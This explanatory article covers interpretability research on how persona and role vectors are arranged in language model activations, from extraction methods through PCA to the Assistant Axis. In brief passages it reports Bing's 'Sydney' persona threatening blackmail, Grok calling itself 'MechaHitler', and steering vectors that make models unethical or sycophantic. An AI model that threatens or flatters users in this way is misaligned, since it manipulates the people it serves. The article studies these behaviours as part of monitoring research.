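# The geometry of persona and role representations in language model activations

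## Activations, personas and what a geometric claim says

Large language models can answer the same question as different characters, such as a pirate when told to play one or a helpful assistant by default. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, which differ from character to character. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and study how the points for different characters are arranged, including whether they cluster or line up along an axis and how many dimensions they span. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by examining their internal numbers. A developer who can locate a character inside a model may also be able to notice when the model slips into a different one.

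### From text to points in a space

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer then adds an update to every token's vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bank" ends up with a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The rest comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities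 for the next token.

The running vector that the layers keep adding to is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer communicates with the others through it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a token that starts with the vector $h_0$ has, after layer $\ell$, the vector

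$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because everything enters by addition, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to look for something as persistent as a character.

An activation here is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) records 4,096 numbers after each of the 94 layers of a Qwen3 model, so an answer of a hundred tokens would produce 9,400 lists. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The formulas for lengths and angles in that space are the ones from school geometry, with more terms.

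The individual coordinates mean very little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and the weights that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Coordinate 17 would then hold a different number than before for every token. Rotation preserves the distances and angles between points, which is one reason to study those instead of the coordinates.

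### Why one model has many characters

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain why pretraining produces characters. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants, so a model that captures this will predict the story better. The same goes for a forum thread with several participants, or a speech by Barack Obama. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona statistically, as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Because they persist, inferring them from the first paragraph helps the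 model predict the second.

Developers then post-train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. The Assistant becomes the model's default character. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training selects and refines this character from a repertoire the base model already has. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus and Shanahan, and are unsure how complete this account is.

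There is some direct evidence that the repertoire comes first. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched copies of OLMo-3-7B saved throughout pretraining for vectors that correspond to traits. They found usable ones within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before any assistant training. Adding these early vectors to the finished assistant's activations still shifted its answers towards the trait. The study covers four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour), and humour barely emerged by the end of pretraining, so the evidence is stronger for some traits than for others.

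The default persona is also less fixed than the word "default" suggests. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how, in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called "Sydney", which declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and how xAI's Grok later sometimes identified as "MechaHitler".

"Persona" has no agreed definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues observe that recent papers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue for a stricter definition of a persona as a stable profile that can be recognised across contexts. On their view, an assistant that plays Voldemort but still refuses harmful requests has changed its role but not its persona. The geometric literature mostly uses the term loosely, for any character the model is expressing, whether it comes from a prompt or is the default produced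 by training.

### Direction, projection, distance and cosine similarity

Four notions do most of the work in this literature. A direction is a vector considered without regard to its length; the usual way to write one is as a vector $u$ of length 1. The projection of a point $x$ onto that direction is $x \cdot u$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the point to the line through $u$ and reads off how far along it lands. Distance is the length of the difference between two points, $\|x - y\|$. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

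$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\| \, \|y\|}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the average activation was (3, 4) for a judge, (6, 8) for a lawyer and (4, 3) for a ghost. The judge and the lawyer point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are 5 units apart. The judge and the ghost have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and are only about 1.4 units apart. The judge's nearest neighbour is therefore the lawyer by cosine similarity but the ghost by distance. Projecting all three onto the judge's direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives 5 for the judge, 10 for the lawyer and 4.8 for the ghost. The judge and the ghost nearly coincide along this line because a projection discards everything perpendicular to it.

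Unlike in two dimensions, two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how this undercut earlier research that found unrelated concepts to be perpendicular and took that as a sign of meaningful structure, since random concepts can be nearly perpendicular too. High cosine similarities also need care, because real activations tend to share a large common component that makes every pair more similar.

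### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis connects the geometry of activations to meaning. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that projecting onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction moves the model's behaviour towards it. The idea dates to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors roughly obey sums such as king − man + woman = queen. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stated the hypothesis for neural networks in general and made the term popular. In 2024 Smith separated a strong version, on which all of a model's features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false. For example, Engels and colleagues found that models lay out the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues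 object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Work that gives each persona a single vector relies on that approximation and has to show that it holds for each persona.

### Six claims

"Personas have a geometric structure in the model" can mean at least six different things, each with its own kind of evidence.

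1. Personas can be told apart. Evidence: a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier trained to read a label from activations, names the persona correctly in conversations that played no part in its training.
2. Personas form clusters. Evidence: in the original space, personas within a group lie much closer to each other than to other groups, with sparsely filled gaps between, and the same groups come back when researchers change the questions.
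3. Personas vary along few dimensions. Evidence: a handful of directions accounts for most of the variation across a large and deliberately mixed set of personas, and for more of it than in a suitable random comparison.
4. One axis dominates. Evidence: the leading direction accounts for far more variation than the next one, and stays much the same when researchers swap in a different list of personas.
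5. The space is flat, or it is curved. Evidence: points along the straight line between two personas either resemble activations the model really produces, which favours flatness, or fall where it produces none.
6. The model uses the structure to produce its behaviour. Evidence: moving an activation along the proposed direction changes the character of the output as predicted, and an equally large move in a random direction does not.

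Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for the next. The least demanding claim is that personas can be told apart, but even that has to be tested on fresh conversations, because with a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested on held-out conversations, using 30 handwritten personas and three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each method by AUC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes reached 0.97 on Llama, 0.73 on Qwen and 0.80 on Mistral. A classifier based on the nearest neighbours in cosine similarity got 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57 from the same activations. A high probe score is therefore not evidence that personas form clusters,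 since in Qwen and Mistral a probe could recover the persona fairly well even though conversations in the same persona were scarcely neighbours.

A low probe score can also mislead, because the score depends heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model's activations contained the information, but under different labels from the ones the researchers tried first.

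One claim about shape can hold without the others. If 200 personas are spaced evenly along a straight line, they have one dimension and one dominant axis, the line is flat, and there are no clusters. If the line is bent into a ring, a single number (the angle) still locates every persona, but the variation splits equally between two perpendicular axes, so neither dominates. The midpoint between opposite personas now falls in the empty middle of the ring. Personas in 200 tight clumps scattered in random directions would have perfect clusters and many dimensions. A t-SNE plot, which places points on a plane so that neighbours tend to stay neighbours, could at best support the claim about clusters. It cannot settle whether variation runs mainly along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

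The space of personas within a single model may be flat in some places and curved in others. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that the straight line between some pairs of personas crosses regions where no observed persona lies and where the model's behaviour becomes incoherent. For other pairs, the straight and curved paths nearly coincide.

All of this depends on which personas are chosen. Three personas can differ along at most two dimensions in any model, and a list of mostly wizards and ghosts will have different main axes from a list of office jobs. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The same standard suits claims about personas. "Persona space" can only mean the space spanned by a particular set of persona vectors, in one model at one layer.

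Whether the model uses the structure is a different kind of question from the other five, which are about how the points are arranged. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which a probe can detect, and using it to compute the output, which requires an intervention to test. The standard intervention is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. When Anthropic did this with a vector for "evil", the model started talking about unethical acts, and with one for sycophancy it flattered the user. These results show that those directions causally affect the model's behaviour. They don't show that a direction captures everything about how the model represents the trait, a caution Barez and colleagues give about the well-known direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. They also don't show that the larger arrangement,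 with its clusters and main axes, helps produce the behaviour.

Two models could in principle behave almost identically while their personas lie at quite different angles. Elhage and colleagues (2022) note that one could apply a random linear transformation to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, leaving the model functionally identical. Such a transformation can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching changes distances and cosine similarities. The rescaling steps in a transformer limit this freedom in the residual stream but do not eliminate it.

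## How persona and role vectors are computed

Even within one model, the angles between personas depend on how researchers reduce hundreds of answers to a single vector for each persona. Most researchers compute either a trait vector or a role vector. A trait vector is the model's average activation while it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, minus its average activation while it suppresses that trait. A role vector is the average activation over answers given in one role, such as judge or ghost. Both can be called persona vectors, although many papers reserve that term for trait vectors.

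### Trait vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues published the method for computing trait vectors in 2025, in the paper that Anthropic's summary describes. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's first message), a list of questions and a scoring guide. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example pair for impoliteness, in which one prompt calls for harsh answers and the other calls for respectful answers that still give the model's honest opinion.

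The model then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. Twenty questions and five prompts of each kind give 100 answers that should show the trait and 100 that should not. The questions themselves don't ask for the trait. To illustrate "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

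Models do not always play the character they are asked to, so a second language model judges their answers. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, follow Chen and colleagues in keeping only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 on both portrayal of the intended character and coherence. Without this filter, an assistant's refusals to play an evil character would count as evil answers and pull the average towards the default.

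What remains is averaging and subtraction. For an answer $a$ with $T_a$ tokens, let $\bar h_\ell(a)$ be the average of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over those tokens. If $A^+$ is the set of surviving answers that show the trait and $A^-$ the set that suppress it, the trait vector is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+} \bar h_\ell(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A^-|}\sum_{a \in A^-} \bar h_\ell(a), \qquad \bar h_\ell(a) = \frac{1}{T_a}\sum_{t=1}^{T_a} h_{\ell,t}(a)$$

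This gives one vector per layer. Researchers then pick the layer where steering has worked best, usually one in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

Subtraction is the main step in isolating the persona. An answer about a lost wallet produces activations that reflect wallets, English, and the format of a chat reply, and so does the answer it is paired with. *SYNC* (2026) says the difference cancels what the paired answers have in common and leaves the persona direction. This is a little optimistic, because anything that regularly accompanies the persona, such as longer sentences, also survives the subtraction.

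Filtering answers by the judge's scores can also unbalance the two averages. Suppose a model will play evil when the question is about money but refuses when it is about children. The evil average then covers only money questions while the other average covers both, so the "evil" vector partly represents the topic of money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by filtering answers in pairs. It keeps a question only if the answer meant to show the trait scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50, then averages the differences within the pairs. If every answer passes the filter, this gives the same vector as filtering answers separately.

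The details of the prompts do not matter very much to whether the vector steers the model. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, had different language models write the opposed prompts and found that using larger models brought only incremental gains on a personality benchmark. Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the prompts more, because they used base models, which are not trained to follow system prompts. They described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. They also tried dialogues and narrated stories. An "evil" vector computed from any one of the three formats made the model more evil in all three, with a statistically clear effect in eight of the nine combinations.

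Steering is a weak test of claims about geometry, though, because two vectors can both steer a model while pointing in quite different directions. In the same study, the earliest vectors that could still steer the finished assistant had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

### Role vectors

To map many characters at once, Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. The model being studied answers every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. For comparison, it also answers each question five times as itself, four times with system prompts such as "Respond as yourself"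 and once with no system prompt, giving another 1,200 answers.

A judge model then sorts the answers. An answer counts as "fully" role-playing if the model takes on the character without mentioning that it is an AI, and as "somewhat" role-playing if it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. Lu and colleagues discard the rest. They compute a separate vector for each group with at least ten answers, so a role such as "robot" can have two vectors. The 275 roles yield 377 vectors in Llama 3.3 70B, 448 in Gemma 2 27B and 463 in Qwen 3 32B.

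If $A_i$ is the set of answers in group $i$ and there are $N$ groups, the role vector and its centred version are

$$r_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a \in A_i} \bar h_\ell(a), \qquad \tilde r_{i,\ell} = r_{i,\ell} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{j,\ell}$$

Lu and colleagues use the middle layer unless they say otherwise. *The Granularity Axis* (2026), a study of 75 social roles, describes the same two-stage average, first over the tokens in each answer and then over answers. This gives a 20-token answer the same weight as a 500-token one, whereas averaging over all tokens at once would give longer answers more weight.

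A trait vector is the difference between two positions in activation space, such as those for impolite and polite. Before centring, a role vector is a single position, and a role such as ghost has no obvious opposite to subtract. Centring solves this by subtracting the average role from each role vector, so that all roles share a reference point.

### What to subtract

Centring role vectors by subtracting their mean moves the origin, which changes the angles between the vectors but not the distances. For example, the role vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of (100 − 1)/101 ≈ 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after centring.

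Raw activations have a large component that all roles share. Centring removes it by subtracting the mean, but this also affects the cosine similarities between roles. Any two vectors become exact opposites when centred on their own mean, whatever they represent. More generally, centred vectors add up to zero, so if $N$ of them have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine similarity is $-1/(N - 1)$. This is −0.5 for three roles and nearly zero for 275. A negative cosine between two roles in a short list therefore doesn't show that the model represents them as opposites. The mean also depends on which roles are in the list. Adding fifty more ghost roles would move the mean towards the ghosts and shift the centred vectors of all other roles slightly away from them.

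A neutral baseline is another option. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, subtract the activation that the model produces when it answers the same question under its default prompt. Writing $d$ for the default activation and $\bar r$ for the average role, their kind of vector splits into two parts:

$$r_i - d = (r_i - \bar r) - (d - \bar r)$$

The first part is the centred role vector. The second, $d - \bar r$, is the Assistant Axis, which is the same for every role. Vectors computed against a neutral baseline therefore all include the same shift away from the assistant, which makes them look more alike than centred ones. Across six occupational roles, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that between 36% and 84% of a vector's squared length lay along one shared direction. They ruled out answer length and formatting instructions as explanations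 but did not compare the direction with the Assistant Axis. The algebra suggests that the shared direction is largely the Assistant Axis computed from six roles, with its sign reversed.

The choice of baseline changes the reported angles a good deal. With the neutral baseline, the vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were about 37° apart in Llama-3.1-8B. If the mean of the six role vectors had been subtracted from each instead, the average angle between them would have been just over 100° for any six roles, assuming the resulting vectors had equal lengths. Angles from papers with different baselines can't be compared directly.

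Subtracting an opposite, as in the trait recipe, amounts to adding two steps together. If $h^+$, $h^0$ and $h^-$ are the average activations with the trait, by default and with its opposite, then

$$h^+ - h^- = (h^+ - h^0) + (h^0 - h^-)$$

If the step from the opposite trait to neutral and the step from neutral to the trait run along the same line, the choice between an opposite and a neutral baseline affects only the vector's length. Otherwise, it also affects the direction. Sun and Zhang found some evidence that the two steps may not share a line when they built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas. Prompts that encouraged altruism moved the model's activations along this vector, but prompts that encouraged self-interest left their position along it about the same as with no such prompt. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift in a money-sharing game from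 $15 to as much as $55, while steering away from it had weak and erratic effects. Sun and Zhang offer two explanations, which a single vector between selfishness and altruism can't distinguish: the default model may already be self-interested, or altruism and selfishness may lie on different axes.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports one direct measurement of how much the choice of baseline can change a vector's direction. Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed the Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B twice from scratch, and the two results had a cosine similarity of 0.969, an angle of about 14°. They then built an assistant vector with the trait recipe, using five roles from the far end of the axis as the opposite instead of the average of all roles. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.831, an angle of about 34°. The two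 vectors are clearly related, but they differ by more than rerunning the experiment would explain.

*Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025), an early paper on role vectors, uses another baseline. For each of 29 occupations, such as chemist or lawyer, a language model wrote 128 short requests that a person in that occupation might make. Potertì and colleagues averaged the activations on these requests and subtracted the average on 128 generic ones. Unlike in later methods, the two sets contain different questions, and the prompts include no instruction to play the role. The "chemist" vector could therefore mostly represent chemistry rather than the role of a chemist.

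Sampedro Mazon and colleagues designed their questions to avoid this problem. Each role answers 15 questions from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles, and the two groups get equal weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built from one group and a vector built from the other had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama, the averages were 0.77 and 0.55. Some of the role's signal evidently carries over to questions outside its field.

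### Which tokens and which layer

Potertì and colleagues also differ in reading the activations at a single token position, after the user's request and before the model writes anything. Wu and Henriksson computed vectors in three ways: averaging over the answer, averaging over the prompt, and taking only the prompt's last token. They used the answer average in their experiments, as most of this literature does. The usual reason, which *SYNC* states explicitly, is that no single token conveys a persona. A word like "the", for example, looks much the same in a pirate's answer as in anyone else's.

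A vector taken from the last token of the prompt, however, can't pick up the wording of the answer, because the answer does not exist yet. Information about the persona is already present at that point. Anthropic's researchers found that the strength of the "evil" vector on the prompt predicts how evil the coming answer will be. But the wording of the prompt does leak into the vector, and a vector taken before the answer starts will miss a character that emerges only as the model writes.

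Averaging over an answer has the reverse weakness. If a model begins as a ghost and returns to its assistant voice halfway through, the average lies between the two, possibly far from the activations of any token. The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning before answering, since the reasoning may not be in character. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) handles this by averaging only over the tokens after the reasoning. Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode.

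The choice of layer is partly convention. Wu and Henriksson use one layer about halfway through each model for all traits, while Sun and Zhang use layer 20 of 28. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested several choices of layer on separate questions and chose layers 19 to 21 in Qwen and layer 12 in Llama because steering worked best there. Across the three Qwen layers, the angle between the vectors for the mergers lawyer and the law professor ranges from 48.8° to 53.1°. A difference of a few degrees rarely matters for steering, but it can change which of two roles is closer to a third.

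For each occupation, Potertì and colleagues tried every layer in the first 80% of the network and every position after the request, and kept the combination that scored best on exam questions from the matching field. This makes sense if the aim is to raise exam scores, but it makes the 29 vectors hard to compare with one another because they can come from different layers. The angle between "chemist" and "lawyer" may reflect a difference in layer as well as in role.

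### Sampling noise

Language models generate text partly at random, so repeating an experiment gives slightly different vectors. If the noise in each answer is independent, averaging $n$ answers reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. That factor is about 35 for a role that keeps all 1,200 answers and about 3 for a role that barely passes the ten-answer minimum. The second role's vector is therefore about eleven times noisier, but a map that plots each role as a single point doesn't show this difference.

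How much this matters depends on the size of the noise relative to the differences between roles. Suppose a role's true centred vector has length $s$ and a single answer typically strays from it by a distance $\sigma$. In thousands of dimensions, the noise in one run is almost perpendicular both to the true vector and to the noise in another run. Two independent averages of $n$ answers should therefore have a cosine similarity of about

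$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

If the vector from a single answer differs from the true vector by five times the true vector's length, two independent averages of 1,200 answers each have a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.29 for averages of ten.

The formula works well on real data. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues repeated their whole extraction 30 times for each role. At a standard sampling temperature of 1.0, two extractions of the least consistent role in Qwen had an average cosine similarity of 0.915. From this, the formula gives a similarity of 0.994 between averages of 15 extractions, which matches the lowest value they measured. Their vectors are therefore highly repeatable, at least with the same questions, prompts and judge.

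Noise also makes the measured vector longer. Its expected squared length is $s^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so the role with ten answers in the example above would appear almost twice as far from the centre as it is. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, saw what may be the same effect with opposed examples of behaviours such as a "vegan" persona. As they added examples, the raw difference between the two sides shrank and the vector steered better. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), whose method removes several persona directions in turn, reports little change in its scores between 10 and 350 samples. But those scores are based on the steered model's text, which can stay much the same while a vector's direction shifts.

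The 35-fold reduction in noise is a best case, because the 1,200 answers come from only five system prompts and so are not independent. An odd prompt affects a fifth of the answers however many questions are asked, so averaging reduces noise from the prompts only by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. The choice of questions matters less as long as all roles answer the same ones, since centring then removes its effect. Centring works less well when the judge rejects most of a role's answers. Ten remaining answers can cover at most ten of the 240 questions, and the role vector will partly reflect which ten.

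Yoo and colleagues studied 31 languages and found that the judge used to filter answers accepted 82% as fully in character in languages that are common on the web, but only 38% in the rarest group. Two independent runs agreed at 0.886 in Swahili and 0.969 in English. The smaller number of accepted answers probably explains part of this gap. The axis is also shorter in the rarer languages, so the same amount of noise changes its direction more.

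Something similar probably happens with Lu and colleagues' roles. They observed that models asked to be a lawyer or a debugger usually still describe themselves as an AI, which puts those answers in the "somewhat" group. The "fully lawyer" vector, where it exists, is therefore likely to be computed from fewer answers than "fully ghost". If so, the positions of the "fully" vectors are less certain the closer the role is to the assistant. Using the same number of answers for every role would even this out, but it would mean discarding most of the data for roles that the model plays readily.

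## Principal components of role vectors and the Assistant Axis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main ways in which roles differ by identifying the directions along which their vectors vary most. Comparing the vectors two at a time would be impractical, since 463 vectors form more than 100,000 pairs. In Lu and colleagues' role vectors, the leading direction, PC1, ran from ghosts and bards at one end to analysts and consultants at the other, with the model's default assistant close to the analysts. They concluded that personas differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. This is a fair reading for their list of roles, but other lists have produced other leading directions.

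### How PCA works on role vectors

Take the $N$ centred role vectors $\tilde r_1, \dots, \tilde r_N$ at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix $R$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, the variance of the roles along $u$ is the average of their squared projections:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\tilde r_i \cdot u)^2 = u^\top C u, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N} R^\top R$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance matrix. PCA looks for the $u$ that makes this variance as large as possible. The solution is an eigenvector of $C$, meaning a direction that $C$ stretches without turning:

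$$C u_k = \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \text{share of variance explained by } u_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, which equals the variance along PC1. PC2 has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to PC1, and so on.

Suppose four roles have the centred vectors (3, 1) for an evaluator, (3, −1) for a consultant, (−3, 1) for a ghost and (−3, −1) for a bard. The variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so PC1 is the horizontal direction and explains 90% of the variance. A researcher has to name PC1 by looking at which roles lie at each end. Lu and colleagues do this using the cosine similarity between each role vector and the component, which they treat as the role's loading. (In most statistics textbooks, a loading describes the contribution of an original coordinate instead.) The evaluator's loading on PC1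 is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and the ghost's is about −0.95. Which end is positive is arbitrary, because $-u_1$ satisfies the same equation as $u_1$.

PCA squares the projections, so a role twice as far from the average as another counts four times as much, and a few extreme characters can influence PC1 more than many ordinary ones. The percentages also refer only to differences between role vectors. On 18,777 ordinary assistant answers, the components together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the answers' content and sentence structure.

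### The leading components in three models

The table gives three of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first three components. An egregore, which appears twice, is a group mind from occult tradition.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | bohemian, trickster, bard ↔ engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster ↔ evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith ↔ interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
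| PC2 | chef, bartender, playwright ↔ synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore ↔ procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm ↔ teenager, amateur, fool |
| PC3 | archaeologist, collector, composer ↔ teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath ↔ hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger ↔ robot, mathematician, virus |

Each model's activation space has its own coordinates, so the angle between Qwen's PC1 and Llama's PC1 has no meaning. Lu and colleagues instead correlated the role loadings between models. The PC1 loadings correlated above 0.92 for every pair, so the three models, each from a different company, order these roles in almost the same way. But all three played the same roles and answered the same questions, so the agreement doesn't show that a different set of roles and questions would give the same PC1.

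Agreement between the models drops quickly after PC1. Qwen's and Llama's PC2 correlate at 0.89, and both seem to range from collective to individual characters. Gemma's PC2 correlates with theirs at less than 0.61 and looks more like a range from informal to systematic. Qwen's and Llama's PC3 correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is nearly unrelated to either.

Some of this disagreement may come from how PCA picks components. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their eigenvectors explain the variance about equally well, and small differences between models determine which two PCA returns. Comparing the planes that PC2 and PC3 span would be a fairer test of whether the models share this structure.

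The PCA did not include the default assistant, so its position on the components is informative. Lu and colleagues projected the average default activation onto each of the top ten components and measured its distance from the nearer end of the roles' range, as a fraction of that range. A value of 0 means level with the most extreme role, and 0.5 means exactly in the middle. The default assistant was close to the extreme on PC1, at 0.03, and well inside the range on the other nine components, at 0.27 to 0.50.

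"Generalist" is among the roles most similar to the default Assistant in all three models, as are "interpreter" and "synthesizer" in two. The least similar roles include "fool", "zealot" and "narcissist" in Gemma and Llama, and "poet", "leviathan" and "pirate" in Qwen. The traits closest to the default also differ between models. They are "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" in Qwen, and "strategic" and "patient" in Llama.

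In a five-week project for a course run by the AI safety organisation BlueDot, Demir (2026) found a similar PC1 in a newer model, Gemma 3 27B. Demir first converted the raw activations into interpretable features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Assistant-like roles again fell at one end of PC1 and theatrical ones at the other. The project was small, but it suggests that the pattern also holds in a newer generation of models and when activations are converted into features.

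### The Assistant Axis as a difference of means

PC1 led Lu and colleagues to define the direction towards the assistant more directly, as a difference of means. This direction, the Assistant Axis, is the default activation minus the average role vector, where the average includes only the "fully" role-playing vectors.

PC1 depends only on how the roles differ from one another, while the Assistant Axis depends only on the default and the average role. Their cosine similarity was still above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer, even though these definitions allow the two directions to be perpendicular.

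A cosine similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1. The other half consists of differences between the default and the average role that PC1 doesn't capture. The two vectors are very closely aligned for a space with thousands of dimensions, but they are not the same. Writers often conflate them. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study uses "Assistant Axis" for the leading component in its main text and for the difference of means in a caption, and Beckmann and Butlin describe the axis as the first principal component.

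Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because PC1 need not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release than the Llama they mainly studied, they found that PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default did not lie at one end. The difference of means still points towards the default in such a model, by definition. It also worked somewhat better than PC1 in their experiments on preventing harmful answers.

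An average also needs less data than a full map of the roles. Yoo and colleagues recomputed the axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 randomly chosen roles and 50 questions, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. Two of their own runs were about as similar to each other, so using about a ninth of the roles made almost no difference. But their roles came from the original list, and a different kind of list could still have a different average.

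A difference of means exists for any model and any set of roles, so its existence is not evidence about how personas are arranged. The substantive finding is that this difference aligns with PC1, which makes it the main axis of variation among these roles. Lu and colleagues made this claim in their original abstract, but in their ICML 2026 abstract they describe an axis in activation space without saying that it is the leading component.

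### Traits instead of roles

As a check, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits, such as "speculative", "dramatic" and "acerbic". PC1 runs from "calm" and "methodical" to "edgy" and "mercurial" in Gemma and Qwen, and from "diplomatic" and "supportive" to "petty" and "bitter" in Llama. The PC1 loadings correlate above 0.81 for every pair of models, a weaker correlation than for roles.

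The later components agree better than they did for roles, with no correlation below 0.70. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 runs from literal and grounded traits to metaphorical and artistic ones, and PC3 from accessible to erudite. Gemma's components differ somewhat, with PC2 separating "concise" from "exploratory" and PC3 separating "accommodating" from "arrogant".

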